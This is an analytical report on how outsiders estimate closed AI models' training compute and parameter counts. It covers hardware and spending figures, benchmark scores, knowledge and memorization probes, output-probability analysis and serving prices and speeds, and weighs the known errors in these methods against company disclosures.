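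The length of the run is also easy to get wrong. Epoch AI studied 38 language models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, an analyst who used the 90-day length of a 2022 run for a 2026 run would underestimate the later run's length by a factor of 3.8.

The size of a known cluster can give a rough upper limit on training compute. Epoch calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and methods keep improving and a developer that started later would end up with a better model. At 50% utilization for nine months, the 100,000 chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four times the central estimate. The developer probably used much less, since it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. But a developer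 can exceed this limit by adding chips partway through a run or spreading training across several sites.

### Working back from money

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute into dollars for Epoch. They divide the FLOP total by what one chip achieves in an hour, which is its peak speed times utilization times 3,600 seconds, and multiply by the hourly price of the chip. Run backwards, the formula is

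FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization.

Denain and Wu assume that Nvidia's H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 an hour per chip and 35% utilization, a dollar buys about 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. They allow for prices from $1.50 to $3.00 and pretraining utilization from 15% to 35%. This utilization range is lower than Epoch's usual one because the H800 has slower connections between chips. Across both ranges, the compute that a dollar buys varies nearly fivefold.

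Reinforcement learning is harder to convert into FLOP because the model spends much of the time generating its own attempts at tasks, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give chip utilization as 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At such low utilization, a reinforcement learning stage could take a large share of a training budget but add fairly little to the FLOP total.

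Even a precise conversion from cost to compute requires the cost of the training run itself, and companies usually report much broader categories of spending. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute spending went to the final training of released models. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending from the companies' IPO filings and matched it to models released one quarter later.

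| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The shares are rough, partly because about 40% of MiniMax's final training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because they removed Hailuo's training cost but couldn't remove its research spending.

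Denain and Wu warn that final training runs' share of spending differs from their share of computation. Final runs use chips at higher utilization than experiments do. For example, if final runs take 10% of spending at 35% utilization and everything else runs at 15%, final runs perform about 21% of the FLOP.

A company's spending can give a very loose upper bound on its training compute, as Anthropic's case shows. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimate. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization, that would buy about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If 60% of the money went to R&D and final training runs took 10% to 23% of that, the total would fall to between 4 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, shared among all the models in training. Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, whose price and speed would differ.

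The narrower range also depends partly on other compute estimates. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of MiniMax's and Z.ai's final runs mostly from FLOP figures in Epoch's database. Anyone who applies those shares to another company's budget assumes that the company spends like MiniMax or Z.ai and that the database's figures for their models are accurate.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

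When there is too little evidence about hardware, data or spending, Epoch may estimate compute from a model's benchmark scores. Its researchers take models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then read off the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate more stable, and the researchers can adjust it using what they know about the developer's resources.

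The method assumes that the closed model's developer gets as much capability from each FLOP as the developers of the reference models. Epoch tries to make this more plausible through its choice of reference models. For leading models from 2024, it used only those at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also holds back some benchmark results to check that the estimates stay reasonable without them. This check can catch an odd result on one benchmark, but a developer's better methods will probably raise its model's scores on most benchmarks, making the compute estimates consistently too high.

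Using compute figures imputed from benchmark scores to measure how compute affects those scores is circular. Suppose that among the reference models, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score by 10 points, and that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 60. If a closed model scores 70, the curve puts it at 10²⁶ FLOP. But suppose its developer used only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with methods five times as efficient. An analyst who plots the score of 70 against the imputed 10²⁶ FLOP will miss the fivefold improvement in methods and find that tenfold compute adds 10 points, which the imputation had already assumed.

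Here the curve gives the model's *effective* compute, 2 × 10²⁵ × 5 = 10²⁶. This may be useful as a rough measure of capability, but it can't separate the effect of scaling from that of better methods. Adding more models with imputed compute makes the relationship look more certain than it is, because they all lie close to the curve.

Epoch therefore labels these estimates and tells users to exclude them from any analysis of benchmarks and compute. Filtering by label won't remove estimates that make the same mistake informally. For example, an analyst who can't decide whether a training run lasted 60 or 120 days might pick 120 because the model is so good, which also uses capability to estimate compute.

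### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch grades its estimates by the width of their 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31, which is where the previous section's factor of 30 comes from. Epoch still grades a hardware estimate Confident if only the utilization is missing. Sometimes more details are missing, as in Epoch's example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers didn't say what precision they used or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

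Epoch grades its GPT-4 estimate Speculative because it had only secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. The estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the grade allows for a true value anywhere from about 6 × 10²³, roughly Chinchilla's compute, to 6 × 10²⁶. That range may be too wide for compute, because Epoch gives each model a single grade for compute, parameters and data, based on whichever is least certain. A poor estimate of the number of parameters can therefore lower the grade even when the compute estimate is fairly good.

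The interval widens when an analyst compares two models. If one model used ten times the compute of another, and both estimates are Confident with independent errors, the estimated ratio could range from about 2 to 47. If both are Likely, it could range from about 0.4 to 260, so the analyst can't be sure which model used more.

### Anthropic's statement as a test

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic released information that allows a partial test of these methods. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses for training. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports him saying that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post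 on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI companies' compute, compared the statement with an earlier guess of about 3 × 10²⁶ FP8 FLOP for the initial training of Opus 4.x, a series of large Claude models. Nesov now thinks some Opus models were below 10²⁶ FLOP, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. The table compares the earlier assumptions with Nesov's revised ones. The token counts and compute totals are calculated from Nesov's figures, assuming a 90-day run at 40% utilization for the hardware estimate.

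| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute from size and data | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Compute from hardware | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |

The two methods agreed closely both before and after the revision, although both totals fell by a factor of about four. The earlier agreement was therefore no evidence that the estimate was right. The two calculations weren't independent, because Nesov had chosen a model size and amount of data to suit the assumed compute budget.

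Nesov had assumed FP8 partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, which suggests that Nvidia expects developers to train in FP8. With a smaller model, Nesov also had to assume that Anthropic's chips were less efficient at serving customers, to keep the company's estimated profit margins plausible. The revised figures are still guesses, and other combinations would also fit Anthropic's statement. For example, the model could have 650 billion active parameters, as first estimated, but have been trained on fewer than 40 tokens per active parameter.

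An error of about a factor of four would be too large for Epoch's Confident grade but well within Likely. The true error could be smaller or larger, since Anthropic gave only an upper bound and didn't say which models were under it. The error also depends on whether Anthropic converts 8-bit operations to 16-bit equivalents. If it does, Nesov's original 3 × 10²⁶ becomes 1.5 × 10²⁶, and the smallest error consistent with the bound falls from a factor of three to 1.5. Even an error of 1.5 would matter legally, because the original guess put Opus 4.x above the American threshold of 10²⁶. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss very capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers.

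The statement covers only "most" released models, and the exceptions are probably the largest ones. Nesov notes that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as could Opus 5.5. The statement also leaves out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the loss curve Anthropic published the same day includes three of these, from August, September and November. Outside researchers therefore lack the compute figures they most need to measure the capability gains from the largest increases in compute.

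Attributing compute to a particular model is also getting harder. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue pretraining existing models and release the results under new version numbers. Under Epoch's convention, the total for such a release includes all the compute used to train its predecessor. A developer that counted only the additional training would report a lower total for the same model.

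### Other estimates that met the facts

Anthropic had earlier corrected an article by Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, by telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. Mollick then added a note, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that also gives the model's training cost as a few tens of millions of dollars. The cost formula would have correctly placed the model below 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 an hour and 35% utilization, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even $50 million at $1.50 an hour buys only about 4 × 10²⁵.

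Extrapolating from earlier GPT models gave a poor estimate of GPT-5's training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. OpenAI published no compute figure, but evidence from outside analysts indicates that GPT-5 reversed the trend. This is a good reason not to assign a model more compute simply because it has a higher version number.

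All three errors were overestimates, but that doesn't show that outside estimates are generally too high. Two of the three corrections came from Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although McCandlish acknowledged that it can't see their data. A company also has more reason to correct an estimate that makes it look wasteful than one that makes it look efficient. For Anthropic's models, though, estimates based on other companies' efficiency now seem likely to be too high.

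Nesov's revisions also show that the ratio between two compute estimates can stay the same when both estimates change. Anthropic has delayed a large pretraining run until January 2027, and Nesov has cut the estimate for it from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8 to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ in BF16. Nesov cut the estimate for Opus 4.x by the same factor of four, so the estimated ratio between the two models is still about 20. The ratio would change if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.x in BF16 and used FP8 for the new model, because the same chips running for the same time would perform at least twice as many operations in FP8.

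## Estimating model size from a model's answers

To count the operations in a training run, an analyst needs the model's number of parameters, which developers of closed models keep private. But anyone can question a closed model, and researchers have found ways to estimate its size from its answers. Most of these methods measure how much the model has memorized, and some use the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.

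### Why knowledge takes up space

A model can compute that 347 × 28 = 9,716 without having seen the problem before, because the same procedure works for every multiplication. The year a small museum opened can't be computed, so a model that reliably gives the right year must store it in some of its parameters.

A model can store only a limited amount of information per parameter. Experiments have put the limit at 1.4 to 3.6 bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer), depending on the architecture and how researchers measure it. At 2 bits per parameter, a model that stores a billion facts of 50 bits each would need at least 25 billion parameters.

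What a model knows therefore sets a lower bound on its size but no upper bound, because a large model may also show little knowledge. Its training data may have left out the facts being tested, or its developer may have trained it to decline to answer when it is unsure.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, turned this idea into a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. Its 1,400 questions cover facts such as the founding year of a university or the research area of a little-known computer scientist. They are divided into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 questions each. Li sorted the questions using six reference models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question goes into the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, or into the seventh tier if none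 does.

A model's score, A, is the average of its seven tier scores. Li compared the scores of open-weight models with their known sizes and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of size:

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The revised version of the paper uses 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Its α is 0.159, so a model ten times as large scores about 16 points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Li's published estimates imply a β of about 0.242.

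Turning the formula around gives the size of a closed model from its score:

N = 10^((A − β)/α)

For a model that scores 70%, the exponent is (0.70 − 0.242)/0.159 ≈ 2.88, and N is about 760 billion. Li's 90% prediction band extends a factor of 3.2 either way, so the true size could be anywhere from about 240 billion to 2.4 trillion. The estimate doubles with every 4.8-point increase in score, so anything other than size that moves the score by a few points can change the estimate substantially.

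Li also predicted each open model's size from a fit to the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula estimates total parameters, because scores followed these more closely than active parameters. This is presumably because the facts are spread over all the experts.

A knowledge score should indicate a model's size better than a reasoning score does, because better methods have improved small models' reasoning but so far haven't increased the number of facts they hold. Open models of a given size have been gaining about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Li's knowledge questions, the gain at fixed size is about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

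### How the estimates changed

In the first version, Li estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, OpenAI's o1 at 3.5 trillion and GPT-4o at 720 billion. The figures spread quickly. Two researchers then reran Li's code as a sanity check and reported on LessWrong that they had found two serious faults.

About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. A quarter of the questions about researchers concerned someone who shared a name with another researcher.

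The other fault was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing, so a small model that guessed on the hardest tiers should have had negative scores there. Li's paper said that these scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This raised the small models' scores and made the fitted line too flat. A tenfold increase in size added about 15 points with the zero floor and about 28 after the corrections. A closed model that scored ten points above a trillion-parameter open model would be estimated at 4.8 trillion parameters on the flatter line and 2.3 trillion on the steeper one.

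Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper. The new version removes 89 faulty questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant.

| Estimated parameters | First version | LessWrong correction | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
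| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 740 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 660 billion | 770 billion |
| 90% band, either way | factor of 3.0 | factor of 5.7 | factor of 3.2 |

The estimates in the middle column are not necessarily correct. The critics presented their estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the method is sensitive to its settings, and their fit to the open models was worse than Li's (R² of 0.82, compared with 0.92).

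Li then tried twelve combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models, and got estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The fit to open models doesn't settle which combination to use, since one with an R² of 0.91 gave 7.6 trillion and another with 0.88 gave 3.1 trillion. The prediction bands are calculated as if the scoring rule were right, so they leave out this uncertainty. Li, who had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days and without outside review, concluded that the method could not yet reliably size closed models.

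The critics did confirm that factual recall at a given size had not improved over time, and they thought the basic idea sound.

### Pairs of models that should match

Two models with the same number of parameters should get the same size estimate. Li's formula estimates Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B at 3.5 to 4.2 times their true size, but it estimates Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia made by giving Llama 3.1 70B more post-training, at seven times its true size. Post-training alone seems to have changed the estimate by a factor of up to two.

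Letting a model reason before it answers can shift its estimated size further. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Under the revised formula, that gain makes the model's estimated size twelve times larger, although its parameters are the same.

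This may explain the first version's odd result for o1 and GPT-4o. Outsiders commonly believe that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model, which would make the two the same size, but Li's estimate for o1 is 4.9 times the one for GPT-4o. If each estimate has a 90% band of a factor of three and the errors are independent, their ratio should be within a factor of about 4.7 of the true ratio 90% of the time. If the sizes are equal, the result is therefore just outside that range. The gap corresponds to about ten points of score, which is unsurprising because o1 reasons before answering and GPT-4o doesn't. Someone who took the estimates at face value would have concluded that OpenAI improved o1's reasoning by making the model five times as large.

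Refusals cause the biggest distortions. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so a model that declines to answer gains nothing and loses the points it would have earned from lucky or half-remembered answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which the formula converts to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the two models are the same size, but a 22-fold reduction is very hard to believe.

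The Claude Opus line shows the same pattern. With reasoning turned off, versions 4.5 to 4.8 are estimated at 890 billion, 1.3 trillion, 540 billion and 240 billion parameters, while their refusals increased. A mild penalty for wrong answers largely restores the expected order. But someone has to choose the penalty, and that choice made the first version of the estimates so unstable.

Wrong answers can also indicate whether two models share weights. Two independently trained models almost never give the same false founding year for an obscure bridge. Li took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of these questions, which suggests shared weights. The median for pairs from different companies was zero. For consecutive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the overlap was under 10%, which Li takes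 as a sign of new training runs.

The overlap in errors is evidence about whether a release involved fresh pretraining, and it doesn't depend on the size formula. But the counts are small, between 7 and 71 shared errors per pair, and no one knows how much overlap remains when a developer continues pretraining an old model. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1, which apparently share a base, overlapped on only 23%.

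### What the calibration leaves out

Li's formula also assumes that closed models learned from roughly the same kind of text as the open ones. How well a model knows a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in its training text. Models recognized 44% of the programming-language researchers in Li's sample but only 18% of the computer architects, whose citation counts were slightly higher on average. A developer that filters its corpus towards code and mathematics, or replaces web pages with synthetic exercises, will get a model that knows fewer obscure facts for its size, so the formula will underestimate that size. This bias could well grow, because obscure facts have little commercial value. Longer training presumably raises the estimate, because it gives a model more chances to learn each fact.

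Every estimate above 1.6 trillion parameters also extrapolates beyond the largest calibration model. Only two calibration models have about a trillion parameters or more: Kimi K2.5 (counted together with its near-twin K2.6) and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose score changes by 17 points depending on whether it reasons. Newer releases can help by extending the range. Willison reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026.

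### Completing famous sentences

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests recall of well-known texts instead of asking factual questions. The test uses 37 works that practically every large training corpus contains, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. Each prompt gives the model between 4 and 24 words from one of these works, and the model has to supply the next word. Larger models predict the next word correctly more often.

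This partly addresses the training-data problem, because a developer would have to exclude the Bible deliberately. Nikolić couldn't inspect the companies' training data, but checked whether models agree on which texts are easy. The models' rankings of the 37 works had an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for four recent, obscure works.

The results for all the texts and lengths give 444 numbers per model. Nikolić reduces them to one number, z, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. For 19 dense open-weight models, size in billions of parameters follows

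N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

with an R² of 0.95. A model with z = 2 would have about 142 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, the prediction was always within a factor of two.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to estimate because each prediction uses only some of their parameters and the dense curve usually underestimates their size. For these models, Nikolić gives only a lower bound, which is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target beats by a statistically significant margin across the texts, whichever is larger.

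On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the lower bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the listed size. Nikolić reports that none was too high, but the tightest one is doubtful. It gives WizardLM-2 8x22B at least 151 billion parameters, against a listed 176 billion, which is 8 × 22 billion. Mistral, which trained the underlying model, puts the total at only 141 billion because the experts share some parameters. By Mistral's count, the bound is 10 billion too high.

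Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models.

| Developer | Lower bounds, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 433; Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6: 405; Haiku 4.5: 49; 3.5 Haiku: 35 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 405; 3.1 Flash-Lite: 124; 2.5 Flash: 104; 2.5 Flash-Lite: 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3: 217; GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o: 111; GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 mini: 12; GPT-3.5 Turbo: 9; GPT-4.1 nano: 3; GPT-5.4 nano: 2 |
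| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Max: 104; Qwen3.6 Flash: 35; Qwen3.5 Flash: 27 |

The comparison with dense models can only return the size of one of those models, and none of them is between 124 and 405 billion parameters, so models of quite different sizes can get the same bound. The identical bounds for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 therefore can't support Nikolić's reading that OpenAI stopped enlarging its models and improved them by other means. If these bounds are as loose as those for the open mixture-of-experts models, a bound of 111 billion is compatible with a true size anywhere from about 130 billion to a trillion. The gap between 124 and 405 billion also explains why Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash share a bound of exactly 405 billion, the size of the largest dense models in the set.

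The bounds are more useful for ruling out estimates. Li's formula puts Sonnet 4 at 49 billion parameters, but the lower bound here is 405 billion. Both can't be right, and Li's figure is more likely to be wrong because the refusals readily explain why it is so low.

The disagreement over GPT-3.5 Turbo is harder to explain. Its score on Li's questions implies about 245 billion parameters, while Nikolić's curve gives 17 billion before halving. If it is a mixture-of-experts model, that would account for some of the gap.

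### Width from output probabilities

Another approach uses the numbers a model computes when it generates text. Before choosing a token, a language model reduces the text so far to a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and is usually in the thousands. The last layer then gives each token in the vocabulary a score by multiplying the d numbers by fixed weights for that token and adding up the results. A vocabulary often has over 100,000 tokens, so there are many more scores than the d numbers used to compute them.

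As a result, the scores can't vary freely. In a model with a width of two, each list of scores is some amount of one fixed pattern plus some amount of another. Once an observer has seen two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every later list is a weighted sum of those two, however large the vocabulary. With a width of 4,096, the same happens after 4,096 lists, provided none is a weighted sum of the others. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that all the outputs lie in a subspace with as many dimensions as the model is wide. Counting the dimensions gives the width exactly.

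In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on commercial services. For under $20, they extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed their widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most providers have since restricted the features the method depended on.

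*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the information can still be recovered through a restricted API. Its method, NightVision, needs only the probability of each token the model produces. On 32 open models, it estimated width with an average error of 23%, or 9% for mixture-of-experts models. Its estimate was exactly right for four of the 32 and within 10% for twelve.

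Estimating a model's size from its width also requires knowing its depth and architecture. A conventional dense transformer with L layers and width d has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion. Because the width is squared, overestimating it by 23% overestimates the size by 51%, even if L is known. A mixture-of-experts model can have many times more parameters than the formula gives, because adding experts changes neither width nor depth.

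NightVision therefore adds measurements of response time, and estimates depth and total parameters with an average error of about 53% for models of 3 billion parameters or more. This error is not directly comparable to Li's factor of 3.2, which is a 90% band, because an average can be moderate even when a few estimates are very wrong. The depth and size figures also rely on the width estimate being accurate. On a commercial service, response times depend on the provider's hardware and load as well as on the model.

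The method is also expensive. Ellis and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters required more than 200 billion tokens of queries, which would cost more than $2 million at $10 per million tokens. The method can't be used on a service that returns only text.

### Grok and other models of known size

The best check on size estimates for a closed model comes from xAI. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk told an investor conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That implies 3 trillion parameters for each of the two existing models.

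Li's revised formula gives 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. Both are about a third below the figure Musk disclosed, which is well inside the formula's band. The first version gave 3.0 to 4.1 trillion for Grok 4, which is at least as close, so the disclosure isn't evidence that the revision made the estimates more accurate. It also isn't a very demanding test, because the band for Grok 4 runs from 620 billion to 6.3 trillion and Musk's figure was public five months before Li's paper.

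Alan D. Thompson, who publishes size estimates for AI models, estimated Grok 3 at 3 trillion parameters in February 2025 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion that July, before the sizes were disclosed. He based these estimates partly on prices, xAI's chip supply and comparisons with open models. Thompson counts them as two matches that validate his approach, but they are closer to one because xAI used the same size for both models. The newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gave a less accurate figure for Grok 4 at launch, 1.7 trillion parameters.

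A later Grok model allows a rough test of whether the estimates track changes in size, which matters more for studying scaling than the accuracy of any single estimate. In June 2026 xAI finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model about three times as large as the one then in service, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). The model in service would therefore have had about 500 billion parameters. If it was Grok 4.20 or a model built on the same base, Li's revised estimate of 690 billion is about 1.4 times the actual size. In that case, the size would have fallen sixfold from Grok 4 to this model while the estimates fell by a factor of 2.9, so the estimates got the direction right but understated the change by a factor of about two.

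Neither Nikolić nor Ellis and colleagues report results for these Grok models, so the methods can be compared only on open models. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. Li's first version gives an estimate of 3.1 trillion, the LessWrong correction gives 680 billion, and Nikolić gives a lower bound of 405 billion.

Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but Li's formula gives 18 billion and Nikolić's curve 37 billion. Li suspects that the model refuses too many questions. But Nikolić's test contains no factual questions to refuse and also underestimates the model's size, so the cause may instead be the training data or the small share of parameters that the model uses at a time. Both methods measure how much a model has memorized, so both will underestimate a model that memorized unusually little for its size. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between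 either one and an estimate from prices or speed.

### From size to compute

Estimating pretraining compute with the rule C = 6ND requires a model's active parameter count, but knowledge probes estimate total parameters, and Musk's figure of 3 trillion for Grok 4 is also a total. Among open mixture-of-experts models, the active share ranges from about 3% in Trinity Large to 16% in one version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which uses 47 billion of its 300 billion parameters. If Grok 4 has exactly 3 trillion parameters, that range would give it between 98 and 470 billion active parameters.

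The number of training tokens is also unknown, and it can differ widely between models of the same size. Longer training and more parameters both raise a knowledge score, so the score can't be used to work out the token count. If Grok 4 trained on between 15 and 40 trillion tokens, its pretraining compute was between 8.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if its total size were known exactly, the model could fall below the European compute threshold or above the American one.

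## Inferring size and efficiency from prices and speed

A developer can keep its model's size private but must publish a price, and any customer can measure the model's output speed. Both depend on size, because a larger model needs more chip time for each token. Nesov argues that the cost of serving a model depends mostly on its active parameters and stored context, not its total parameters. If so, prices could be used to estimate the active parameter count, which is the N in C = 6ND and can't be obtained from knowledge probes.

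### What serving a token costs

To generate a token, the chips read the model's weights (its parameter values) and the KV cache from memory and do the arithmetic. The KV cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Reading usually takes longer than arithmetic, so providers group many users' requests into a batch and read the weights once for all of them.

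Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, with short conversations and no delay between chips:

time per step = the larger of pN/W and 2Nb/F

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, N the number of parameters, W the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of requests in the batch, and F the arithmetic speed in FLOP per second. In each step, reading the weights takes pN/W seconds and the arithmetic takes 2Nb/F seconds. The chips do both at once. A step produces one token per request and takes at least pN/W seconds, so no request can get more than W/(pN) tokens per second.

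Eight Nvidia H100 chips can together read about 2.68 × 10¹³ bytes per second. A model with 200 billion active parameters at one byte each has 2 × 10¹¹ bytes to read, so the limit is

(2.68 × 10¹³) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 134 tokens per second.

The cost per token depends on how many users share the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens costs about $33 if one user has all eight chips, $0.52 if 64 users share them, and $0.11 if 295 do. In all three cases, each user can get at most 134 tokens per second. Beyond about 295 users, the chips take longer to do the arithmetic than to read the model's weights, so extra users slow everyone down without lowering the cost.

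Stored context reduces the savings from sharing, because each user has their own. Llama 3.1 405B stores about 258,000 bytes per token at one byte per number. Sixteen conversations of 100,000 tokens would take up 413 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights. Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens because the chips can process a whole prompt at once, as if it were a large batch.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the calculation because different users' tokens go to different experts. If a model sends each token to an eighth of its experts, a batch of 16 tokens will use about 88% of the experts on average. The speed limit based on active weights still holds, but a busy service runs well below it because the chips read most of the total weights at every step.

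### From speed to size

Suppose someone measures a closed model at 67 tokens per second. On eight H100s at one byte per parameter, that speed is consistent with 400 billion active parameters. It is also consistent with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 200 billion at one byte on chips that reach only half their peak bandwidth. Four-bit weights, which Epoch AI assumed when it estimated the industry's capacity to serve models, would raise the estimate to 800 billion.

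The provider may not be using eight chips, either. More chips read the weights faster, but they also have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the delays from these exchanges eventually cancel the gain. Erdil calculates that, with the number of H100s that maximizes speed, Llama 3 8B can generate 966 tokens per second, Llama 3 70B 234 and Google's PaLM-540B 86. Maximum speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of model size. Google measured the same pattern on its own chips, where PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. If a provider chooses the number of chips for speed, a model that runs half as fast is therefore about four times as large, rather than twice as large.

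How close serving speed comes to the maximum also varies between providers and between models from the same provider. The company Fireworks served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second (41% of Erdil's maximum) and Llama 3 70B at about 150 (64%). Under the square-root rule, using one of these percentages in place of the other would change the estimated size by a factor of 2.4.

Speculative decoding can exceed this limit. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, so the large model can accept several tokens each time it reads its weights. When estimating serving costs, Nesov assumes an average of three tokens per step for a related technique in which the model itself predicts several tokens ahead. At that rate, the 200-billion-parameter model could generate 402 tokens per second on eight H100s, and an observed speed of 134 tokens per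 second would be compatible with 600 billion parameters.

### From cost to price

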